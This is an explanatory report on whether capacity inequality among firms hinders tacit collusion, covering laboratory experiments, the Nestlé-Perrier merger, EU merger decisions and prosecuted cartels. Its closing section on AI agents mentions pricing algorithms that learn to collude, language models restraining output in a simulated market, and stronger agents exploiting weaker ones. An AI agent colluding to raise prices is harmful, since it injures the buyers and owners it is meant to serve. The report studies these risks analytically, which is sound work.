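With the number of firms held fixed, participants charged about 12 points less in unequal markets than in equal ones. With equality or inequality held fixed, they charged about 20 points more in markets with two firms than in markets with three. The one-shot price correctly predicts higher prices with two firms, but wrongly predicts higher prices in unequal markets. If a lower δ* means more collusion, the repeated-game model is right about inequality but wrong about the number of firms, since it ranks three equal firms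 as the most collusive of the four groups.

A merger between two of three equal firms reduces the number of firms and makes their capacities unequal. The average price rose from 64.69 to 73.39, but with six markets of each kind, the difference could easily be chance. If a competition authority then made the merged firm transfer 67 units of capacity to its rival, the market would have two firms with 201 units each. Participants charged even higher prices in markets of that kind.

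Inequality lowered the price by 21 points with three firms but by only 5 with two, and the 5-point difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Yet inequality raises δ* more with two firms (from 0.50 to 0.67) than with three (from 0.33 to 0.40).

Strictly applied, the repeated-game model predicts no difference between the four markets. The chance of another period was never below 5/6, or 0.83, which is higher than every δ* in the table. If participants had colluded whenever the deviation test allowed it, the price would have been 100 in all four markets. Reading δ* as a ranking assumes that people collude more readily the further the chance of another period is above δ*. That is plausible, because a participant can't be sure what the others will do, but it is not part of the model. Fonseca and Normann call the approach standard, and concede that it is a rough reading of the theory.

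### Did the participants collude?

There is little direct sign of collusion. Fonseca and Normann report that all the firms in a market charged the same price in only 12 of 480 cases, two of them at a price of 100, and never in two consecutive periods. In markets with equal firms, the average price was well above the one-shot prediction, but nearly every individual price was in the range that a firm might sensibly choose without colluding. For three equal firms, that range runs from about 24 to 100, so an average of 65 could come from participants who never thought of colluding.

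The unequal markets are harder to explain, because their prices were below the one-shot level. If inequality merely prevented collusion, prices should have fallen only to that level. In the market with 268 and 134 units, the large firm has 166 buyers whom its rival can't supply, and in the one-shot equilibrium it charges them 100 half the time. Participants in that role charged 100 only 11 per cent of the time. Their median price was 74, close to the small firm's 70. With capacities of 160, 134 and 108, the three firms' prices were statistically indistinguishable.

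Many prices in the unequal markets were also lower than any firm had reason to charge. In the market with three unequal firms, the largest does better at 100 than at any price below 36.25, so its rivals have no reason to go below 36.25 either. But 36 per cent of the prices in that market were below this limit, and 17 per cent of prices in the market with 268 and 134 units were below the corresponding limit of 62. In the two equal markets together, only 6 of 660 prices were too low in this sense.

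Part of the price gap arose because participants with large firms made little use of their market power. The experiment is therefore better evidence that inequality lowered prices than that it did so by weakening collusion.

### Spare capacity and price cycles

Fonseca and Normann studied these markets again in 2013, this time giving all firms the same capacity and varying how much they had. They compared the prices with the one-shot equilibrium and with an Edgeworth cycle, in which firms undercut one another until one of them goes back to 100. They had reason to expect cycles, because Brown Kruse and colleagues had found in 1994 that cycles described behaviour in a similar experiment better than any other single theory.

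The table includes the two equal markets from the earlier experiment. Their one-shot predictions differ slightly from the original ones because Fonseca and Normann recalculated them for whole-number prices, the only prices participants could choose.

| Capacities | δ* | One-shot price | Average price over a cycle | Observed average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175, 175 | 0.50 | 84.34 | 85.71 | 84.96 |
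| 201, 201 | 0.50 | 69.08 | 75.63 | 78.44 |
| 225, 225 | 0.50 | 55.21 | 66.67 | 60.50 |
| 250, 250 | 0.50 | 40.23 | 60.00 | 54.04 |
| 300, 300 | 0.50 | 0 | 50.00 | 40.48 |
| 116, 116, 116 | 0.33 | 70.00 | 79.63 | 73.51 |
| 134, 134, 134 | 0.33 | 37.03 | 61.94 | 64.69 |
| 150, 150, 150 | 0.33 | 0 | 50.00 | 41.73 |

When firms are equal, the critical discount factor δ* does not depend on capacity anywhere in this range, so it cannot explain why the observed price with two firms fell from 85 to 40 as their capacity grew. The one-shot equilibrium predicts the direction of the change but overstates its size, and participants still charged about 40 where it predicts zero. The cycle average is closer to the observed price than the one-shot equilibrium is in five of the eight markets, and it is never off by more than ten points.

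Individual participants followed the cycle only in part, moving on average a little less than half of the way each period to the price that the cycle implied. One participant explained afterwards that she undercut her rival by a little each time until the rival's price was around 30, and then raised her own price to 100, because selling to the 75 buyers left over would guarantee her 7,500.

Clear collusion was rare here too. Both firms charged 100 in 16 per cent of periods when they had 175 units each, mostly because of one pair out of six. In the other two-firm markets this happened in no more than 2 per cent of periods, and in three-firm markets the firms never all chose the same price. Fonseca and Normann suggest that the cycles are an imperfect form of tacit collusion. When firms have little spare capacity, the first to go back to 100 loses little, so being predictable does participants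 little harm. This is speculative, since a short-sighted firm with no thought of cooperating would also take each step of the cycle.

Cycles account well for prices in the equal markets of the 2008 experiment, which are within three points of the cycle average, but not for prices in the unequal markets. If the large firm raised its price back to 100 as soon as that was profitable, prices would average about 68 with capacities of 160, 134 and 108, but participants charged 44. With capacities of 268 and 134, prices would average about 81 on the same assumption, but participants charged 73.

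A possible reason is that unequal firms reach the turning point at different prices. In the market with 160, 134 and 108 units, the largest firm does better by raising its price to 100 once the price has fallen to about 36. The middle firm reaches this point at about 24, and the smallest at about 6. If the largest firm hesitates, the others go on cutting. Equal firms reach the turning point at the same price, so any of them may start the next cycle. Fonseca and Normann did not test this explanation.

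### Other kinds of inequality

In a 1992 experiment that Fonseca and Normann discuss, Mason, Phillips and Nowell had pairs of firms choose quantities and found that pairs with different costs competed harder than pairs with the same costs. But firms with different costs also have trouble agreeing on a collusive outcome. Their joint profit is highest if the less efficient firm shuts down, and without side payments that firm would get nothing. Firms that differ only in capacity have no such conflict over the price, because 100 is the best collusive price for all of them.

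In Davis and Holt's 1994 experiment, as Gomez-Martinez describes it, moving capacity among five sellers gave the large ones market power, and this affected prices more than reducing the number of sellers did. The result seems to conflict with the finding that inequality lowers prices, but the large sellers could not raise prices by themselves before the change, whereas every firm in Fonseca and Normann's 2008 markets had some guaranteed profit from the start. A transfer of capacity that creates market power can therefore raise prices even if a transfer between firms that already have it does not.

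### Cartels that leave some firms out

Gomez-Martinez tested the theory of partial cartels with 176 students in Amsterdam. Six firms with capacities of 80, 70, 60, 20, 20 and 20 served 120 buyers who would pay up to 10. In a second set of markets, the firm with 70 units had merged with a firm with 20, which left capacities of 90, 80, 60, 20 and 20. Each market lasted 15 periods. Every five periods, participants could pay to join a chat with the others who wanted to form a cartel.

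A cartel of all the firms has a δ* of 0.56 both before and after the merger, because any firm's rivals can serve every buyer and total capacity stays the same. The model of Compte and colleagues therefore predicts that the merger has no effect. But the merger does change which members a partial cartel needs. Outsiders sell all they can make, so a cartel has customers left only if it controls more than 150 of the 270 units of capacity. Before the merger, the three large firms have 210 units, and the cartel would collapse if any of them left. After the merger, the firm with 60 units can leave, because the other two still have 170. It would then earn 540 a period, while the other two would earn 106 and 94.

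Participants formed cartels in half of the 64 markets, but none in which all the firms charged 10. Most cartels consisted of only large firms before the merger, while most included both large and small firms after it. No cartel consisted of just the two largest firms, and Gomez-Martinez suggests that participants may have thought this unfair. Several groups instead formed a cartel of all three large firms, although the smallest of the three would have earned far more by leaving.

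The merger made cartels less durable. In markets where a cartel formed, its members kept to the agreement for an average of 8.9 periods before the merger and 4.8 after it. The average price over all markets fell by about 20 per cent, but this could be due to chance, because participants played in more than one market, leaving only eight independent groups on each side. In markets where the firms in the chat controlled at least 60 per cent of capacity, the price fell by 30 per cent, a statistically significant difference. However, participants decided for themselves whether to chat, which weakens this evidence because the markets compared may have differed in other ways.

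Here too, moving capacity to a large firm seems to have hurt collusion. The merged firm was large enough that the cartel could manage without one of its other large members, which gave the third firm a reason to stay out. The punishment was equally harsh before and after the merger, so softer punishment does not explain the effect.

Darai, Roux and Schneider (2019), in *Mergers, Mavericks, and Tacit Collusion*, let participants decide whether to merge. Each market began with four identical firms, any of which could supply all the buyers. An owner who took over another firm also set that firm's price and shared the combined profit with its previous owner. The average market price was 23 with four owners, 11 with three, 44 with two and 99 with one. The increase from four owners to two is no longer significant once the analysis controls for the period of play.

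Owners in this experiment differ in size only through the number of firms they control, which affects the temptation to undercut but not the punishment. If one owner has three firms and the other has one, the smaller owner serves a quarter of the buyers at equal prices and could quadruple its sales by undercutting. If each has two firms, either could only double its sales. By the deviation test, collusion requires a δ of at least 0.75 in the first market and 0.5 in the second. Darai and colleagues did not compare these two cases, so their prices are evidence about the number of owners rather than about inequality.

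They also found that when participants could chat freely before setting prices, the market price was 100 in all but 9 of 240 periods with more than one owner. Chatting didn't change anyone's financial incentives, so prices had been low without it mostly because coordinating was difficult. The same may be true of the markets in Fonseca and Normann's 2008 experiment, where every firm passed the deviation test but hardly any group settled on a common price.

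### When members differ only in their power to punish

Some experiments separate the two effects of capacity by varying only the power to punish, in games without prices or buyers. In a public-goods game, each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common account. Contributions raise the group's total earnings, but each member earns more by keeping the money. In some versions, members then learn how much each person contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings.

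Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, studied groups of four in which one member did more damage than the others for each unit spent on punishment. They compared these groups with groups of equal members, controlling for the average power to punish. They saw reasons why inequality could either help or hurt cooperation. A strong member can discipline free riders alone, so nobody has to wait for someone else to bear the cost. But that member also has less to fear from punishment than members of an equal group, and cooperation comes to depend on one person's willingness to punish.

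Nikiforakis and colleagues found that, on balance, unequal groups cooperated as much as equal ones and were as efficient. Strong members contributed about as much as weak ones, punished more and earned more. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that strong members contributed less, so the finding on contributions is less secure.

In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) had 120 participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. After each round, players could spend one unit to punish their partner, who lost one unit if the punisher was weak and four if the punisher was strong. Each participant played 50 rounds with a partner of the same type and 50 with a partner of the other type. The table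 gives the percentage of rounds in which players cooperated.

| | With a weak partner | With a strong partner |
|---|---|---|
| Weak player | 70 | 77 |
| Strong player | 78 | 84 |

Weak and strong players both cooperated more with a partner who could hurt them more. This fits the deviation test, where a firm's loss under punishment depends on its rivals' capacity as well as its own. Cooperation in unequal pairs was almost exactly halfway between the levels in the two kinds of equal pair, so inequality itself neither raised nor lowered it. However, the figures leave out rounds that either player chose to skip, and weak players skipped 19 per cent of rounds with a strong partner, compared with 12 per cent with a weak one. Some of the extra cooperation may therefore reflect which rounds they chose to play.

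Actual punishment did little to increase cooperation. Players who had defected were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated, and also being punished did not make them any more likely to do so. In some circumstances, punishment made them more likely to defect again and to punish in return. Weak players retaliated against strong ones in about a fifth of the cases where they could, although Bone and colleagues had expected them to be too cautious. Strong players never retaliated against weak ones. Such retaliation was impossible in the public-goods experiment because members did not learn who had punished them.

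*The Effects of Social Distance and Asymmetric Reward and Punishment* (2022) reports less cooperation when one side could punish more effectively than the other, although some other experiments find that unequal power is harmless. Participants chose between cooperating, competing and punishing, so a player who punished couldn't also cooperate in that round. A firm in a price war similarly can't charge the collusive price while it punishes.

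The cost of punishing also matters. Nikiforakis and colleagues cite four earlier studies in which people punished free riders less when punishing cost more. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (2015) found that when one member of a group was better placed to punish than the rest, that member was overwhelmingly the one who did. In the experiments by Nikiforakis and colleagues and by Bone and colleagues, a strong player paid no more than a weak one for each act of punishment and did more damage with it. By contrast, a price war costs a large firm more than it costs a small rival.

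## Do merger cases and real cartels fit the theory?

In February 1992 Nestlé bid for Perrier, the largest supplier of bottled water in France. Nestlé already owned the Vittel and Hépar brands. The only other large supplier was BSN, the French food group now called Danone. Nestlé planned to transfer Volvic, one of Perrier's main springs, to BSN. Nestlé and BSN would then each have had 38 per cent of the market, and small local producers the rest.

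European merger law at the time barred mergers that created or strengthened a dominant position. If Nestlé had kept Volvic, it would have had 53 per cent of sales against BSN's 23. Selling Volvic to BSN would have split sales evenly, so neither firm would have looked dominant. But the European Commission used the case to argue that two firms could be dominant together. It cited high margins and a long history of parallel prices, and concluded that going from three national suppliers to two would make coordination much easier. It ruled out the merger with or without the Volvic sale. In July it accepted a third version, in which BSN still got Volvic but Nestlé also sold several brands, including Vichy and Thonon, and 3,000 million litres of capacity to a new competitor.

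Compte and colleagues calculated the critical discount factor, δ*, for all of these structures. The Commission had kept the firms' capacities confidential, so Compte and colleagues estimated them from hints in its decision. French buyers took 5,250 million litres in 1991. Perrier could supply at least 13,700 million litres a year, and Nestlé and BSN about 1,800 million each, or 0.34 of the market. The table lists the capacity of any firm that could serve the whole market as 1. The last column uses Fonseca and Normann's formula to give the average price in one-shot competition, on a scale from 0 (the cost of production) to 1 (the monopoly price).

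| Structure | Relevant capacities, as a fraction of the market | δ* | Average price without collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | Perrier 1, Nestlé 0.34, BSN 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Merger, Volvic sold to BSN | Nestlé 1, BSN 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Merger, Volvic kept | Nestlé 1, BSN 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Approved version, with a new third firm | Nestlé 1, BSN 1, new firm 0.57 | 0.61 | 0 |

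In the first and third rows, the largest firm's rivals cannot serve all customers, and the formula for that case gives a δ* of 1/1.68 and 1/1.34, respectively. In the other two rows, the rivals can serve all customers, and δ* is 1 − 1/2 and 1 − 1/2.57.

### Why the Volvic sale favoured collusion

Without Volvic, BSN could serve only a third of the market, so even in the worst price war the other two thirds of buyers would have to buy from Nestlé. In the model, undercutting BSN would raise Nestlé's profit by 34 per cent for one period, and punishment would then lower it by only 12 per cent. The sale of Volvic gave BSN about 5,700 million litres of extra capacity, enough to serve the whole country. Either firm could then double its profit by undercutting, roughly three times Nestlé's earlier gain, but a price war would leave it with no profit, a punishment more than eight times as severe as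 before.

This effect did not depend on equal market shares. BSN needed only another 3,450 million litres of capacity to serve every buyer, and δ* would then already have been 0.50, even though Nestlé would still have had about twice BSN's capacity. Compte and colleagues suggest that the sale may have served both an advertised purpose, avoiding single-firm dominance, and an unadvertised one, making collusion easier.

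By standard measures of concentration, however, selling Volvic to BSN made the market more competitive. The Herfindahl index adds up the squares of all firms' percentage shares, and competition authorities treat a high value as a warning. Without the small producers, it comes to about 3,340 if Nestlé keeps Volvic and about 2,890 if BSN buys it.

Compte and colleagues criticise the Commission for paying little attention to how each solution divided capacity. The Commission wrote that BSN could not be expected to compete effectively with a merged firm that kept Volvic, because both would have a strong interest in maximising their joint profit. Compte and colleagues calculate that collusion was hardest under this structure. They suggest that the Commission made its choice because it looked only at the number of large suppliers, or because its reading of the law was new and it wanted a settlement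 that Nestlé would not challenge in court.

Their criticism leaves out the last column of the table. If Nestlé had kept Volvic and the firms had competed, the average price would still have been 0.88, because Nestlé would have had so many captive buyers. Under the approved version, competition would bring the price down to cost. Even if collusion were certain to fail with Volvic in Nestlé's hands, buyers would pay less on average under the approved version unless the firms there had more than an 88 per cent chance of colluding. The Commission had good reason to fear a dominant Nestlé, even though that dominance would have made collusion harder.

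The case applies the theory but does not test it, because nobody compared the predictions with what happened to water prices afterwards. The capacities are rough estimates, and Compte and colleagues say that only the ranking of the four structures matters. That ranking stays the same if the market M is defined as only what the three large suppliers sold, 3,990 million litres, which changes the four values of δ* to 0.53, 0.50, 0.69 and 0.64. But the 0.75 in the table also assumes that the firms keep constant shares during a price war. If all buyers go to Nestlé for one period after a deviation, the two firms can collude at a δ of about 0.66, much closer to the 0.61 of the approved version.

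The ranking also complicates the Commission's case. If the three suppliers were already colluding in 1991, as the Commission suspected, they were patient enough to sustain collusion before the merger. The proposed deal would have made collusion easier to sustain, but blocking it would have left them colluding. The approved version probably would not have stopped them either, because it raised δ* only slightly.

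### What the Commission expected

Tacit collusion is generally legal, so there is no body of prosecuted cases to show where it occurs. In merger control, however, officials must predict whether a merger would lead to it. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2010), in *Tacit collusion, firm asymmetries and numbers*, used these predictions to infer what kind of market the European Commission worried about.

One study searched the European Commission's 2,425 merger reports from 1990 to 2004 for phrases such as "collective dominance" and "tacit collusion", and dropped the reports that mentioned the idea only in passing. That left 62 mergers, most of which affected several products or countries. Together they covered 386 markets. The Commission intervened over collective dominance in 44 of these markets and over the dominance of a single firm in 74, and did not intervene in the other 268.

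Davies and colleagues set aside 154 markets where the Commission had not intervened and had explained that some necessary condition for harm was missing, most often because new firms could enter easily or buyers were powerful enough to resist a price rise. For the other 232, they estimated how the chance of each decision depended on the combined market share of the two largest firms after the merger, and on the second firm's share divided by the first's. Using these two measures, they correctly predicted 80 per cent of the decisions. Both kinds of intervention were more likely when the two leaders had a larger combined share. The Commission was more likely to find collective dominance when the leaders were close in size, and single dominance when they were far apart.

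A companion article, *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies and Olczak, 2008), shows roughly how the findings in merger cases depended on market shares. If the leader would have more than 65 per cent of the market, the model always predicts a finding of single dominance. At 55 per cent, it predicts either single or collective dominance, depending on the size of the second firm. At 45 per cent, it can also predict no intervention, when the second firm is large enough to constrain the leader but too small to be a likely partner in collusion.

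The Commission feared collusion among more than two firms only once in the sample, in 1999, when it blocked the British tour operator Airtours from buying its rival First Choice. The merger would have left three large firms. The EU's Court of First Instance annulled the decision in 2002, and the Commission then became even more cautious. Davies and Olczak found 13 similar mergers between May 2004 and mid-2007, covering 274 markets. The Commission cited the risk of coordination in only two of those markets, and both times it added that the merger would do harm even without coordination.

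These decisions are evidence of what officials believed about tacit collusion, but they can't show whether the officials were right. The Commission blocked or altered the mergers it feared most, so nobody saw how those markets would have turned out otherwise. Davies and colleagues would have found the same pattern if officials had read that equal firms collude more easily and decided cases accordingly.

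The officials' beliefs match the model of Compte and colleagues only in part. Both associate equality with collusion, at least when capacity is scarce. But in the model, three equal firms with scarce capacity need less patience to sustain collusion than two do, while the Commission rarely worried about three. Its view is closer to the laboratory results, in which prices were higher with two firms than with three. The model also compares firms by capacity, while the Commission based its decisions on market shares. Ivaldi and colleagues caution that shares largely result from how firms compete, so the question is which differences in cost, capacity or quality explain them.

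### What prosecuted cartels look like

Cartels that authorities have caught look quite different. Davies and Olczak collected market shares for 41 cartels that the Commission successfully prosecuted between 1990 and 2006. The median cartel had five members and the average was six. The sample leaves out cases involving trade associations, which could have had many more members.

The cartels' members were often very unequal. Davies and Olczak used a model of the Commission's decisions to identify the market structures in which it would have expected tacit collusion. Only five of the 41 cartels had such a structure. Another 11 resembled markets that the Commission would have regarded as dominated by a single firm. In these, the leader typically had around half of the cartel's sales and the next firm a fifth or less. The remaining 25 would have raised neither concern. In most of them, the largest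 member had no more than about 40 per cent of the cartel's sales, and often far less.

These percentages are shares of the cartel's own sales. The median cartel covered about 90 per cent of its market, but seven covered less than 70 per cent, so some firms had smaller market shares than the figures suggest.

Davies and Olczak find little support for the view that one model fits both kinds of collusion. But much of the conflict is with the Commission's picture of collusion as a game for two equal firms, so it doesn't show that the theory fails for cartels. In the formula of Compte and colleagues, δ* equals the leader's share if every firm in the market belongs to the cartel, each member's share of sales matches its share of capacity, and capacity is scarce. It is 0.5 for two equal firms and for any cartel whose leader has half the sales, however many small members it has. For a cartel whose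 largest member has 30 per cent, it is 0.3. By this measure, most of the prosecuted cartels needed no more patience than two equal firms.

If six equal firms could each serve the whole market, they would need a δ of at least 0.83 to sustain collusion, compared with 0.5 for two such firms. We cannot tell from market shares alone whether a cartel's members had that much capacity.

Unequal cartels can exist even if inequality makes collusion harder. Firms that can respond to a price cut within months could still sustain a cartel with a δ* of 0.8. The theory predicts that, other things being equal, cartels should be less common or less durable in unequal markets. Testing that would require comparable markets where firms did not collude, and a sample of only cartels contains none.

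### Why would cartels be larger and more unequal?

Members of a cartel can talk, which helps them find an arrangement that will hold. For two identical firms, the obvious solution is to charge the same price and split the market equally. For unequal firms, an equal split may fail where another division would work, as with the earlier pair that had 80 and 60 units of capacity. Firms that meet can agree on unequal quotas and revise them when a member complains, while firms that only watch one another's prices may never find a division that works. In the laboratory, too, groups that could chat kept prices high where silent groups had failed.

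Explicit agreement also lets firms compensate each other, in money or in other ways. Ivaldi and colleagues observe that dividing production efficiently would give more of the market to low-cost firms, and that this would be hard to sustain without explicit agreements and payments between the firms. The other cartel members could also repay a large firm for what it loses by starting a price war against a small one. But with capacities of 80, 20 and 20, no payments could bring δ* below 1/3, the value for three equal firms with the same total capacity, because every member must still receive enough to keep it from cheating. Each firm must also find it in its interest to make the payments when they fall due, because no court will enforce them.

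Quotas and payments may therefore plausibly explain why cartels can survive with unequal members, but the evidence from the 41 cases does not establish that they do. Davies and Olczak leave it to later research to determine whether cartels with a dominant leader used different internal mechanisms from the rest.

A different explanation is that equal firms have less need of a cartel. In *Explicit vs Tacit Collusion*, Garrod and Olczak (2018) extended their work on secret price cuts to let firms choose between an illegal cartel and tacit collusion. Firms in a cartel secretly share their private information, which avoids the price wars that weak demand would otherwise set off, but they risk being fined. Garrod and Olczak found that illegal cartels are least likely in markets with a few symmetric firms, where tacit collusion is a relatively attractive alternative.

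In the earlier examples with secret prices, the three equal firms could always charge the monopoly price without talking when swings in demand were moderate. A cartel would have brought them only legal risk, while the unequal firms could have avoided price wars by sharing their sales figures. But with the largest swings, the equal firms had a lower average price than the unequal firms and would have gained more from talking.

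If firms choose in this way, prosecuted cartels will tend to come from markets where tacit collusion works badly. A finding that cartels are often large and unequal would then lend some support to the view that inequality hinders tacit collusion. Davies and Olczak cite Joseph Harrington's evidence that prices tend to fall before a cartel forms. This also fits, because some cartels may begin when a tacit understanding breaks down.

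The sample may mislead because it contains only cartels that the authorities detected. A cartel with eight members has more people who might confess than one with two, and a member that feels cheated of its share may be more willing to confess. Small cartels of equal firms could therefore be common but go undetected. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, whose survey of cartel studies Davies and Olczak draw on, raise the same doubt. They add that a cartel may have many members because it has succeeded, since high cartel prices can keep weak firms in business that competition would have driven out. None of the studies discussed here can separate this from the effects of communication.

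### Symmetry in merger guidelines

According to Davies and colleagues, the Commission's 2004 guidelines on mergers between competitors emphasise three factors when assessing the risk of coordination: how symmetric the firms are, how transparent prices are and how much spare capacity there is. The Commission says that firms may find it easier to reach a common understanding if they are alike, especially in costs, market shares, capacity and vertical integration (how far they own their suppliers or distributors). It is more equivocal about spare capacity, because spare capacity has two opposite effects on collusion.

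The Commission thus treats similarity between firms mainly as a help in reaching an understanding, whereas in the model of Compte and colleagues it matters for punishment. The two reasons usually lead to the same conclusion. They can conflict when capacity is plentiful, because collusion may then be easiest to sustain between a very large firm and small rivals, even though that group looks the least symmetric.

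Under the 2023 *Merger Guidelines* of the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission, a merger may raise the risk of coordination if it removes a firm whose incentives differ from those of other firms, or brings the merging firms' incentives closer to those of their rivals. The agencies give the example of a firm with a small market share, which may be less willing to coordinate because it has more to gain from winning new business. In the model of Compte and colleagues, that is true of a firm whose share is small relative to its capacity, but a small firm that already uses most of its capacity has little to gain.

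The theory also raises a doubt about the common practice of approving a merger on condition that the merged firm sells capacity to a rival. Compte and colleagues warn that such a sale prevents one firm from dominating but may help the firms collude, as the Volvic sale would have done. They recommend treating dominance and collusion very differently. An authority that followed their model would first check whether the largest firm's rivals could serve the market without it.

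On 30 April 2026 the European Commission published draft merger guidelines that would replace both the 2004 guidelines and the 2008 guidelines on other kinds of merger. Slaughter and May's *New EC merger guidelines* (2026) describes the draft as a single text organised by the kind of harm a merger might do. Coordination between firms remains one of those harms, according to A&O Shearman's *EU merger control reimagined*. By September, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*, the Commission planned to clarify parts of the draft and finish it by the end of the year. On 4 December, Sofokleousin.gr's *Πράσινο φως σε μεγάλες συγχωνεύσεις στην ΕΕ* (2026) reported that the EU was preparing to approve the new guidelines early the following week. The 2004 guidelines, with their wording on symmetry, were still in force at that date.

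## What plays the part of capacity for AI agents?

An AI agent is a system that plans its own steps toward a goal and carries them out with software tools. Agents that set prices, bid for work or bargain for their owners can have the same incentive to undercut as the firms in the earlier models. But many of them sell work done by software, so the limit on how much they can supply is less obvious.

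In the model of Compte and colleagues, capacity limits both what a member can take by undercutting before the others react and how much harm the others can do together in response. The second limit determines what the strongest member keeps during a price war, since that member can always sell to buyers the others can't serve. Suppose two agents can do 80 and 40 jobs per period in a market where buyers want 100. As with the firms of the same sizes earlier, the larger always keeps at least 60 customers, and the critical discount factor, δ*, is 0.67 when sales are in proportion to capacity (66.7 and 33.3).

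Capacity can do all three jobs because each unit serves one buyer at a time, the units of several small members add up, and members can use the same units both to cheat and to punish. The model also assumes that nobody can get more capacity. The table compares how well six possible equivalents for AI agents do the same three jobs.

| Candidate | Limits what a defector can take? | Limits the others' combined harm? | Fixes what the strongest keeps? | Measure | Speed of growth |
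|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock or output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Units per period | Days to years |
| Computing power and copies | Roughly | Roughly | Yes, if the others can't rent more | Chips, or jobs per day | Almost at once to many months |
| Skill | Only through jobs the agent can't do | Unreliably, as it may not add up | Yes, through jobs only that agent can do | Tests, results of deals | At once, if the owner changes model |
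| Access to tools or customers | Yes | Yes | Yes, through customers only that agent can reach | Customers within reach | At once, if a gatekeeper changes its rules |
| Money | Where agents buy or rent | Where punishing costs money | Not directly | Budget | As fast as the owner adds funds |
| Data | No | Only through skill | Only through skill | No common unit | Usually slowly |

Published work covers parts of this comparison but doesn't connect them. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) sort the differences between agents into availability (whether someone can use an agent at all), quality and quantity. They mention that pricing algorithms may learn to collude, but don't examine how unequal agents would punish one another. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss collusion and unequal agents separately. They warn that stronger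 or more numerous agents may find it easier to persuade or exploit weaker ones. The ratings in the table and the numerical examples with agents below are inferences from the capacity model, not published findings.

### Stock and output

The comparison is closest when an agent sells something that its owner makes or stores. A hotel's pricing agent can't sell more rooms than the hotel has, however capable it is. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors after the competitors adopted price-setting algorithms. Such an algorithm changes how a station sets its price, but not how much petrol it can sell. The existing theory therefore applies to these agents with little change, and the relevant capacity is the owner's.

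A warehouse's stock differs slightly from a factory's capacity because selling it now leaves less to sell later. An agent that empties its warehouse to undercut its rivals has less to sell in the price war that follows, while the rivals still have their unsold stock. Undercutting therefore makes the rivals' punishment stronger. The model leaves out this effect because it assumes that capacity renews every period.

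Market share is a less reliable guide to capacity. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), language models (AI systems trained on text) chose quantities for five firms. The four largest firms held back output, while the smallest, with a 5 per cent share, did not. But a firm's share doesn't show how much more it could produce in a price war.

### Computing power and copies

Hammond and colleagues point out that because software is easy to duplicate, developers can spread the cost of training a system over millions of copies. The number of copies that can work at once depends on the computing power available to run them, so for agents that sell work, computing power is the closest equivalent to factory capacity.

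Converting chips into jobs is difficult, as Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* illustrates. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. It then tried two ways of turning tokens into workers:

- A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through roughly 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equal to about 80 million people.
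- On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million people.

Epoch AI combined the two and settled on 7 million, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. This estimate includes only work that the system can do.

The formula for δ* uses only the ratio of one member's capacity to the total, so some of these errors cancel if all the agents run on similar models. Others remain, because the number of jobs a chip can do depends on the job. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that most of the world's newest Nvidia chips could together produce about 20 billion tokens a second when each request comes with a short text to read, but only 500 million when the text is long. An agent may also do more jobs by using less computing power on each. A price war could then lower the quality of the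 work as well as its price, and the number of customers the agent could serve would not be fixed.

Estimates of each developer's computing power are also uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. On these central estimates, OpenAI has the largest share, at 28 per cent of the total. If Google DeepMind were at the top of its range and the others at their central values, Google DeepMind would have the largest share, at 36 per cent. The inputs to the formula would therefore be rough. These figures are not evidence of collusion. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between research and serving users in 2025. A developer might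 move chips from research to serving customers during a price war, so its capacity to punish could be much larger than its current sales suggest.

Computing power grows faster than most industrial capacity. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. But demand may be growing even faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows 3.4-fold a year, while token use grows about 10-fold. If both trends continued, capacity relative to demand would fall by about two thirds each year. Once capacity no longer exceeded demand, the agents would have no need to collude. Epoch AI's ranges for supply and demand overlap too much to show whether demand has already caught up with capacity.

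### Capacity that arrives after the defection

A firm may have to build a factory to add capacity, but an agent's owner may be able to rent more computing power. An invented example with the same two agents shows why the timing matters. Suppose the smaller agent can rent enough power for 40 more jobs at no cost, and after any defection the agents compete as in the one-shot game forever. The table gives the discount factor, δ, each agent needs to keep to the arrangement.

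| When the smaller agent can use the extra 40 jobs | Sales under collusion | δ the larger agent needs | δ the smaller agent needs | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 66.7 and 33.3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Only after a defection | 66.7 and 33.3 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Only after a defection | 65 and 35 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| At any time | 66.7 and 33.3 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| At any time | 50 and 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

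Without the extra jobs, the larger agent earns 60 a period under competition and the smaller earns 30. With the extra jobs, each agent can serve 80 buyers and earns only 20. If the extra jobs are available only after a defection, they make the punishment harsher for both agents without increasing what either can gain by cheating, so δ* halves if the agents' shares of sales stay the same. Shifting slightly more of the sales to the smaller agent lowers δ* to 0.25, half the value for two equal firms with fixed capacities.

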